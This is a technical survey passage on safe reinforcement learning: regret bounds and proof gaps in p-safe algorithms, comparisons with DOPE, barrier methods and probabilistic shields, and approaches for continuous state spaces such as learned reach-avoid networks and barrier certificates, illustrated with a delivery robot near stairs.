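The 2024 paper proves that the algorithm is safe but does not establish how quickly it learns. In 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues answered this question with bounds on regret. The regret of an episode is the expected cost of its policy minus that of the best p-safe policy. In the five-state example, the average reward is 2.32 under the baseline and 3.97 under the best p-safe policy, so each baseline episode adds 1.65 to the total regret, measured in reward.

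The 2026 paper also drops two restrictions, so the process may leave the forbidden set and safe actions may carry a small risk. The safety theorem is otherwise the same, but it needs the earlier correction that the policy must remember whether the process has already entered U.

With probability at least 1 − 4δ, where δ plays the role of w, the total regret after K episodes is at most of the order of

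|X| √(|A| T³ K) / (p − p_s)

Here T is the maximum run length and p_s is the risk of the baseline policy. The expression omits constant factors and logarithms. The bound on total regret grows with √K, so four times as many episodes at most double it, and the bound on average regret per episode halves.

The bound is of little use for small numbers of episodes. For the five-state example, with costs equal to −0.1 times the rewards, it comes to about 190√K. No policy can lose more than 0.195 per episode, so the bound only improves on this trivial limit after nearly a million episodes, even if we ignore the constants it omits. The proof also drops a term that doesn't grow with K but is about 380,000 in this example.

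The proof also has a gap. One of its lemmas assumes that the program is feasible, but the proof applies the lemma to all K episodes, including those that the baseline controls. For a given system, the regret left out grows only logarithmically with K, so the √K rate still holds.

### Why the baseline's risk matters

The factor 1/(p − p_s) arises because optimism conflicts with caution. The regret proof requires the program's solution to look at least as good as the true best policy, but the tightened limit may exclude that policy, which often uses the whole risk allowance. The proof therefore uses a mixture of the best policy and the baseline, chosen so that the mixture satisfies the tightened limit.

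Suppose the uncertainty penalty adds 0.04 to the calculated risk of both policies. If the baseline's true risk is 0.4 below the limit, the mixture needs only 10% of the baseline, but if that risk is 0.05 below the limit, the mixture needs 80%. The exploration bonus has to make up for the reward the mixture loses, so the 2026 algorithm multiplies the uncertainty by 4T/(p − p_s).

This creates a practical problem, because the designer doesn't know p_s without the transition probabilities. Mazumdar and colleagues compute it from the true model in their simulation. A designer could instead use an upper bound on p_s, since the proof also works with a larger bonus. The baseline theorem gives such a bound if the baseline is more cautious than necessary. In the example, choosing the safe action with probability 0.9 guarantees only that p_s is at most 0.5, which leaves no margin, but choosing it with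 probability 0.95 guarantees that p_s is at most 0.25.

### Why the policy jumps

The solutions allowed by a linear program form a shape with flat sides, and an optimum always lies at one of its corners, called vertices. A small change in the estimates can move the optimum to a distant vertex.

Suppose the robot has two equally safe routes, with estimated costs of 10.0 and 10.1. The program always chooses the first. If new data reverse the two estimates, it switches entirely to the second, even though the estimates have barely changed. These jumps make performance erratic, but they are not a safety violation, since each of the policies can be p-safe.

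Entropy regularization adds a reward for spreading choices over several actions. With an ordinary entropy term of weight 1, the robot would choose the route with the better estimate with probability 52.5% and the other with probability 47.5%. If the estimates reversed, each probability would change by only five percentage points. The 2026 algorithm applies entropy regularization to the expected number of times each action is used, and weights each term by the uncertainty ε̂, so the effect fades as data accumulate. The safety constraints don't change, so the safety theorem still applies.

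### Does entropy remove the factor?

Mazumdar and colleagues state that the entropy version has a regret bound of order |X|√(|A|T³K), without the factor 1/(p − p_s). They conclude that the bound stays stable even when the baseline's risk is close to the limit. The printed proof doesn't support this.

The weight on the entropy term is

α = 8T² / [(p − p_s) ln(2T/(T + η))]

where η is a small smoothing constant. The last part of the proof bounds the regret by two terms, one of which is α times a sum of uncertainties. The next line drops α's dependence on p − p_s. Keeping it gives |X|√(|A|T³K)/(p − p_s), the same order as the bound without entropy.

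The constants are worse with entropy. With the simulation's values of T = 5 and η = 0.1, the coefficient on the sum of uncertainties is about 330 with entropy and 48 without it. A smaller α would not repair the proof, which relies on this value of α to show that the entropy program is at least as optimistic as the original one.

Both versions have the same constraints, so on the same data they become feasible and can replace the baseline at the same time. If no policy is much safer than the baseline, neither can replace it until the uncertainty penalty falls below roughly p − p_s, and that wait grows without limit as p_s approaches p. Entropy may still reduce regret in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it removes the dependence on the safety margin.

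### The five-state simulation

Mazumdar and colleagues compare the two versions on the five-state example with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, averaging the results over five runs. The regret per episode fluctuates strongly without entropy. Adding entropy makes it much steadier and lowers the total regret. The risk stays below the limit in both versions.

This result supports the claim about stability, which also has a clear mathematical explanation. It is weaker evidence for a general reduction in regret, because it comes from five runs on one small example. The simulation also does not test the new features of the 2026 setting, because its forbidden state is terminal and the safe action in states 2 and 3 has a one-step risk of exactly zero.

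It is also unclear whether the simulation used the published constants. With a bonus coefficient of 48, a 0.01 difference in uncertainty between two actions makes their bonuses differ by 0.48, more than the largest difference in their costs, 0.3. The version without entropy would then choose actions mainly to learn from them until it had hundreds of thousands of observations.

### Other ways to stay safe while learning

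Other methods aim to keep every policy safe during learning. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) likewise estimates a model and solves a linear program. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) adjusts a policy directly, without a model. Shields instead check or restrict the choices of another learning algorithm. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield for a fixed risk limit, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies what shields can achieve in general.

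| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mazumdar and colleagues | A safe action in each proxy state, the maximum run length and, in 2026, the baseline's risk | With high probability, every policy has a risk of at most p |
| Bura and colleagues | A safe baseline, its expected safety cost and a fixed run length | With high probability, every policy meets a limit on expected cost |
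| Ni and Kamgarpour | A starting policy strictly inside the limit and a suitable family of policies | With high probability, every policy meets a limit on discounted cost |
| *Probabilistic Shielding* | The transition probabilities that affect safety | Every policy has a risk of at most p |
| Heck and colleagues, safe shields | The transition probabilities | Every shielded policy has a risk of at most p |

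The last two guarantees have no failure probability for misleading data, but they depend on the model being correct.

#### DOPE

DOPE is the algorithm most similar to the p-safe algorithms. It uses almost the same intervals, the most favourable model within them, a reward bonus and a tightened safety limit. It can also learn the safety costs. The main differences are that in DOPE every run lasts exactly H steps and the designer has to supply the baseline.

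DOPE limits a total cost, which can be as high as H, so it multiplies the uncertainty in the transitions by H. The safety function never exceeds 1, so the p-safe algorithms multiply the uncertainty by only three. With H = 100, an uncertainty of 0.001 becomes 0.1 in DOPE and 0.003 in the p-safe algorithms. The reach-avoid formulation is therefore much less wasteful when the limit is on the probability of an accident.

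DOPE's regret bound is of order H³|S|√(|A|K) divided by the baseline's safety margin, where |S| is the number of states. Mazumdar and colleagues' bound grows only as T^1.5, but the two are not directly comparable because DOPE allows the transition probabilities to change from step to step and has to estimate them separately for each step.

Bura and colleagues also show that a long baseline phase is a problem in practice. When they implemented OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee, its penalties were so large that it kept using the baseline for long periods. DOPE performed much better in their simulations, and they attribute this to combining the favourable model with the reward bonus.

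#### A barrier at the safety limit

Ni and Kamgarpour describe a policy by a set of adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. They repeatedly run the current policy, estimate how each parameter affects reward and safety, and make a small change. To keep the policy safe, they maximize

expected reward + η log(safety margin)

where the safety margin is the distance between the policy's expected cost and the limit, and η is a small weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero, which pushes the policy back from the limit. If the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.04, the weight on improving safety becomes ten times as large. The steps must also be small enough not to jump over the limit, so their size depends on the estimated margin and its error.

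The barrier method keeps each policy it tries within the risk limit, with high probability, and its final policy is nearly optimal among those the parameters can express. Many other methods limit only the average violation over all the policies they try, so with a limit of 0.5 they could alternate forever between policies with risks of 0.9 and 0.1.

This safety requires a lot of data. To come within ε of the best reward, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour compare it with a method that needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples but meets the limit only on average. Their limit is on discounted cost, so meeting it doesn't ensure p-safety unless the designer corrects for the discounting of late accidents.

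#### What a shield can allow

A shield observes the run so far and the action that a policy proposes, and replaces the action if necessary. An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both for every MDP if the risk limit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The example has two rooms, and the process enters one of them with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on risk is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room is safe, since its risk is exactly 0.5, but a policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails. When a policy proposes the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second, so the shield can't distinguish the safe policy from the unsafe one.

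An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the other room. It allows every safe policy, but also the policy that always fails. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour, so every policy it allows is safe, but it blocks the fatal action in both rooms. A third shield allows the fatal action in only one room, chosen in advance. Heck and colleagues call this shield saturated because it can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe.

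They have no general algorithm for finding a saturated shield, but they can approach such a shield gradually. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices that the policy proposed, provided that the worst policy it would then allow is still safe. The updates have to wait until the episode ends because immediate updates would allow the fatal action in whichever room the process entered first, and the process would always fail.

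*Probabilistic Shielding* avoids the problem by requiring the policy to specify how it divides its risk allowance. The state includes the current allowance, which starts at p. With each action, the policy also assigns an allowance to every possible next state. The average of these allowances can't exceed the current one, and each must be at least an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk from its state.

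In the five-state example, the process starts in state 1 with an allowance of 0.5. The reward-seeking policy reaches state 2 with probability 0.46875 and assigns it an allowance of 0.16. It reaches state 3 with probability 0.53125 and assigns it 0.8. The probability-weighted average of these allowances is exactly 0.5, so the shield allows the best p-safe policy, although a fixed limit of 0.5 in every state would block it.

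Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the policy with the highest reward among those the shield allows. In six simulated environments, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%, the shielded algorithm stayed safe throughout training and earned more reward than two common methods for constrained learning. The largest environment, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states. The safety calculation could ignore the coins in this game because they affect the reward but not the danger from the ghost.

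The designer still has to know how the ghost moves. *Probabilistic Shielding* suggests learning the safety dynamics in future work, with a cautious estimate that improves as data arrive. A safe baseline policy could collect those data, but the wait would be as long as for the p-safe algorithms if the shield used equally wide error margins.

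## Large and continuous state spaces

The learning algorithms of Mazumdar and colleagues store separate numbers for each state. This works for a few dozen floor cells, but a real delivery robot also has a heading and a speed. If a designer divides each of its four state variables into 100 intervals, the table has 100 million states. With four commands and one move per second, trying each command once in every state would take nearly 13 years.

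Wider intervals make the table smaller but less accurate. If one cell covers positions from 1 to 40 centimetres from the stairs, the risk in that cell depends on the robot's exact position, and therefore on how the robot got there. The process over cells is then no longer Markov, so the recursion for S holds only approximately.

The usual alternative is a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that estimates risk from the state variables. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu list this extension as future work, and their January 2026 paper still assumes finitely many states.

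### One update changes every estimate

Let Ŝ(x; w) be the estimated risk in state x, where w is the list of parameters. TD(0) now adjusts the parameters instead of a table entry:

w ← w + αρ[c + Ŝ(y; w) − Ŝ(x; w)] ∇Ŝ(x; w)

The gradient ∇Ŝ(x; w) measures how strongly each parameter affects the estimate at x. In a table, each parameter is the estimate for one state, so the formula reduces to the earlier update. In a network, most parameters affect the estimates for many states, so a fall from one spot beside the stairs can raise the estimates along the whole edge, including places the robot has never visited. The network therefore needs far less data than a table, but it can also spread an error to states where the estimate was right.

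### How off-policy estimates can diverge

Suppose the robot starts in cell A, beside the stairs. The policy under test always sends the robot from A to cell B and then to the dock, without risk. The baseline policy sends it this way only one time in ten and otherwise straight to the dock. The importance ratio in A is therefore 10 for the move to B and 0 for the direct route. B is away from the stairs, so the robot follows the policy under test there, and the ratio in B is 1.

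The estimate has a single parameter w, with Ŝ(A) = w and Ŝ(B) = 2w. The correct value is w = 0, so the function can represent the true risks exactly. Let w start at 0.1 and the step size be 0.01. In a run through B, two updates take place:

- The move from A to B adds 0.01 × 10 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.01, so w rises to 0.11.
- The move from B to the dock adds 0.01 × (0 − 0.22) × 2 = −0.0044, so w falls to 0.1056.

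Each such run multiplies w by 1.056, and the other runs leave it unchanged. After about 430 runs, the estimated risk exceeds 100% in A and 200% in B, and both estimates keep growing. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. If the policy under test controlled the robot, the first update would have a weight of 1 and each run would multiply w by about 0.97, so the estimates would converge to zero.

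With a table, one importance ratio per update was enough, because the frequency of visits to B affected only how quickly its estimate improved. Here A and B share a parameter, and the baseline visits B too rarely for the corrections there to offset those in A. Also multiplying B's correction by 10 would solve the problem, but on longer routes the weights become products of many ratios, with the enormous variance described earlier. Gradient temporal-difference methods use a second set of parameters to keep linear estimates stable without these products. Another solution is to run the policy under test, instead of the baseline, in a simulator.

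### Small errors near the limit

Even a stable estimate can lead to the wrong conclusion about safety. If a network is exact at the stairwell and the dock and satisfies the recursion to within 0.001 at every living state, its error in the risk can still reach 0.001 times the expected run length, as with errors in the transition probabilities. When runs average 100 steps, the error can reach 0.1, which is twice a risk limit of 5%.

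A low average error can also be misleading. If a network is exact in 990 test states and wrong by 0.5 in the ten beside the stairs, its mean squared error is only 0.0025. Risk often changes sharply near dangerous states, and a smooth function fits worst there.

Estimation errors are a bigger problem when a policy is chosen for its low estimated risk, because this favours policies whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 100 policies all have a true risk of 6%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be around 1%, so the chosen policy will appear to be well below a 5% limit. The owner should therefore use the network to find a promising policy, then test it with new runs.

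### Expanding a safe set from a baseline policy

*Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications*, by Huh and Yang (2020), is an early attempt to learn safely in continuous spaces. The method starts from the states where a baseline policy keeps the risk within a limit, here 20%, and gradually expands this safe set.

The method lets each new policy use part of the gap between the current policy's risk and the limit of 0.2. Let S(x) be the risk from state x under the current policy and W(x) the expected number of steps left. The algorithm forms the function S(x) + εW(x), where ε is the smallest value of (0.2 − S(x))/W(x) in the current safe set. For a state with a risk of 5% and ten expected steps left, for example, this ratio is 1.5 percentage points per step. A new policy qualifies if the function never rises on average from one step to the next under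 that policy. The function is then a barrier certificate for the new policy, and it is at most 0.2 throughout the old safe set, so in theory the safe set never shrinks.

The minimum in this formula can make the method very cautious. If any state in the safe set is at the limit, ε is zero and no new policy may increase the risk anywhere. In a continuous space, some safe states will usually be very close to the limit.

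The algorithm collects data with the most dangerous policy that still qualifies, so that it learns about the edge of the safe set. In a simulation of a mass pushed along a line, with 100 million steps per run, a table-based version found 44% of the true safe set on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. In a simulated robot arm, the neural-network version wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the baseline method.

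These false positives show why the guarantee doesn't carry over to networks. It holds only without approximation error, a condition that Huh and Yang say can't be strictly satisfied in practice. In the robot-arm test, the algorithm switches to its safer policy if fewer than 80% of the last 100 episodes were safe. This is a sensible precaution, but it takes effect only after unsafe episodes have occurred.

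### Learning reach-avoid values in a simulator

Fontanari and colleagues avoid both off-policy learning and real accidents by running a fixed policy in a simulator. Their network estimates the probability of reaching the goal first, without discounting. A second, slowly changing copy of the network supplies the estimate for the next state, which makes training more stable.

No theorem bounds the network's error, so they check it by simulating 4,000 new runs from each of 1,000 states. A state counts as successful if the lower end of its 99.5% confidence interval is at least 0.99, and as unsuccessful if the upper end is below 0.99. Fewer than 4.5% of the states meet neither condition.

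They test the network on a race between two drones and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to travel forward without falling. Both systems have 12 state variables. On average, the network classifies states more accurately than a learned worst-case method. On Hopper, its median rate of missed failures is about 4 percentage points lower, and it raises almost no false alarms. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because a worst-case method doesn't aim to find states with a 99% chance of success. However, an exact worst-case method would never miss a failure, so the learned one's misses show that it got the worst case wrong too.

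Data collection and training take about 8.5 hours for Hopper, compared with six minutes for the worst-case method, which also used a fixed policy there.

Fontanari and colleagues also train a network on falls alone, without a goal, and it classifies every state as unsafe. They attribute this to the lack of any training signal for success. Another possible reason is that the network estimates the chance of never falling, while the test counts a run as safe after 500 steps without a fall. If Hopper has even a small risk of falling at each step forever, this classification is correct.

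They then use the network as a shield. Before each step, it predicts the average probability of success after the fast policy's next action. If this is below 0.99, a more cautious policy takes over. They trained the network with disturbances of up to 0.15 metres per second, and report the following success rates over 11 sets of 100 trials:

| Largest disturbance, in m/s | Without shield | With shield |
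|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 91.0% |

The shield clearly helps, but at the training level its failure rate is 2.8%, not 1%. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the fast policy visits states that were rare in the training data. Even with a perfect network, though, the rule would let risk accumulate. Suppose each fast action causes a fall with probability 1% and otherwise returns the robot to a perfectly safe state. The predicted success is 0.99 every time, so the shield never intervenes, yet after 35 actions the chance of a fall is about 30%. The shield needs to track how much of the risk allowance remains, as *Probabilistic Shielding* does.

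### Adding the equations of motion

If the designer knows the equations of motion, a network can learn from them as well as from simulated runs. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, estimate the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal safely within a time limit. In continuous time, the recursion for this probability becomes a partial differential equation that relates the slopes and curvature of the value function to the system's average motion and noise. Training samples points in the state space and penalizes the network wherever it violates the equation or has the wrong value at the boundary.

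This penalty isn't enough by itself. In a one-dimensional problem with a known solution, training on the equation alone failed in six of ten runs. The failed networks violated the equation no more than the successful ones, but they had learned nearly trivial functions that fit the sampled points and not the true probabilities. Temporal-difference learning found a good policy in all ten runs, but its probabilities were less accurate. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore start with temporal-difference learning and gradually add the equation. This succeeded in all ten runs and was about as accurate as the successful runs of training on the equation alone.

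They also derive an error bound from the average violation of the equation and the boundary values. The bound depends on how sharply the network can change between sampled points, so it is consistent with the six failures. It requires a smooth boundary and noise in every direction, and contains a constant that the designer would have to calculate.

In their larger test, a car has to reach a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. The problem has seven state variables plus the remaining time. One of the seven is road friction, which stays constant during a run, so the noise condition doesn't strictly hold. The bound could still apply separately to each friction value. Adding the equation reduces the mean squared error from 0.0657 to 0.0586, mainly in states far from the training runs, so the root-mean-square error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. A network with errors this large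 can show roughly where recovery is possible, but it can't determine whether a state meets a 5% limit.

### Staying safe without a goal

A patrolling robot or a power plant may have no goal that ends the run. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) computes the highest probability of staying safe forever. The process receives a reward of 1 at each safe step and 0 otherwise, and it can never leave an unsafe state. Over an infinite run, the average reward is therefore 1 if the process always stays safe and 0 if it ever becomes unsafe. The expected average reward equals the probability of staying safe forever, and a linear program can maximize it without a discount factor.

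The method builds a table offline by simulation, assuming a known noise distribution. For a mass pushed along a line, the table has 161 × 161 states and 81 actions. Each state-action pair needs 100 simulated moves, so the whole table needs about 210 million. With four state variables instead of two, at the same resolution, it would need over 5 trillion.

The table's accuracy also depends on the grid. In this example, neighbouring positions are 0.0375 apart, a time step lasts 0.1, and the method rounds each new position to the nearest grid point. A mass moving slower than 0.1875 travels less than half the spacing in one step, so its position in the table doesn't change. The error is probably small here, because the control is strong enough to stop the mass against any disturbance, but the paper gives no bound on the errors from rounding or sampling.

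The computed boundary matches that of an established method without discounting. For an inverted pendulum, the set of safe states nearly doubles as the required probability falls from 1 towards 0.4. These results depend on bounded noise, because with unbounded Gaussian noise the probability of staying in a bounded safe set forever would be zero from every state.

When permanent safety is impossible, the average reward can't distinguish between policies. A robot with a 1% risk of falling at each step and one with a 0.1% risk both score 0. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) instead measures how quickly the probability of survival shrinks. After many steps, this probability is multiplied at each step by a nearly constant factor Λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to safe states. For the two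 robots, Λ is 0.99 and 0.999.

Their algorithm learns an emergency controller that maximizes Λ against the worst choices of a regular controller. It also learns a regular controller with a low average cost, but more slowly. Both use tables, so the method doesn't yet handle large state spaces. The tests used a grid with 23 states and a simplified car simulator with 170.

The final policies had no safety violations in either test, over 100 training runs with different random seeds. But in the grid test, the emergency controller can select a "Shield" mode that blocks any move into an unsafe cell, so it only has to learn to use this mode. The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm converges to, and only if some emergency policy is perfectly safe. It doesn't cover exploration during training, when the process can enter unsafe states and restart.

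The theory also assumes that the process can travel between all safe states under every policy. The car example violates this assumption. Without it, Λ can be 1 even when there is a serious one-off risk. For example, Λ is 1 for a robot that passes the stairs once, with a 40% chance of falling, and then patrols a closed room forever.

### Barrier certificates from samples

A barrier certificate, unlike a network's test score, gives an upper bound on risk at every state. If the model is unknown, the certificate's conditions have to be checked from data. Salamati, Zamani and colleagues do this with scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on infinitely many states with conditions on a finite sample.

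The designer writes the certificate B as a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as polynomials, and runs repeated trials from each sampled state to estimate the average value of B after one step. An optimization program searches for the weights that give the lowest bound on risk while B satisfies the certificate conditions with a margin at every sampled state.

The margin has to cover both the sampling error in the averages and the possibility that the condition fails between sampled states. The designer can rule out such failures only with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the condition can change from state to state. If the constant used is too small, the certificate may be false, and the error won't necessarily show up in the samples.

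Suppose the margin is 0.01, split equally between the two errors. Suppose also that B and each state variable range from 0 to 1, and that the condition changes by at most 0.005 when no variable changes by more than 0.005. The designer then needs 100 evenly spaced values of each variable, which gives 10,000 states for two variables. By Hoeffding's inequality, each state needs about 290,000 trials for 99% confidence in all the averages together, or 2.9 billion trials in total. Six variables would give 10¹² states. With random sampling, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

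The margin also loosens the certificate. If B must fall by 0.01 at each step, a run of 20 steps can add 0.2 to the bound on risk. Such methods therefore often let B rise slightly and guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps.

The data can come from single moves rather than complete runs, and the designer can collect them offline. But the sample has to cover the whole region, including the edge of the stairs, and the robot must return to the same state many times. This is easy in a simulator, but collecting the sample with a real robot would itself be dangerous, and the method does not limit that risk.

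### Abstractions from learned dynamics

A Gaussian process can use data from safer places. In the Martian terrain experiment, it modelled the safety of each state. Here it models the average next state for each state and action, with an error band that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The designer then builds a finite abstraction from cells, as Laurenti and Lahijanian do, but widens the probability intervals to cover the uncertainty about the dynamics as well.

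Suppose the model predicts that a move from one cell will leave the robot, on average, between 30 and 34 centimetres from the stairs, depending on where in the cell it starts. The error band adds 2 centimetres on either side, and the random slip is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The probability of a fall then lies between 0.02% and 0.26%. With unlimited data, the error band would vanish and the interval would shrink to between 0.03% and 0.13%, which only smaller cells could narrow further.

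Working backwards with the most dangerous probabilities in these intervals gives an upper bound on S, and using the most favourable ones gives a lower bound. If each of 20 moves has the risk above, the upper bound is about 5.0% with the current data and 2.7% with unlimited data. If p lies between the two bounds, the owner can't yet tell whether S exceeds p. The owner can then collect more data if the intervals are wide mainly because data is limited, or use smaller cells if they are wide mainly because the cells are large.

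The guarantee requires the true dynamics to be as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes, which usually means that a norm of the unknown function has a known bound. It also requires a known noise distribution, or at least a limit on how often large disturbances occur. As with the Martian terrain, a violation of the smoothness assumption might not show up in the data.

The data are usually collected offline, but they could also come from a p-safe baseline policy. The method doesn't need to restart the robot in chosen states. Where the baseline provides little data, the wide error band raises the upper bound on risk. The abstraction needs a table of cells, so it suits only systems with few state variables. For the 12-variable drone race, ten intervals per variable would give 10¹² cells.
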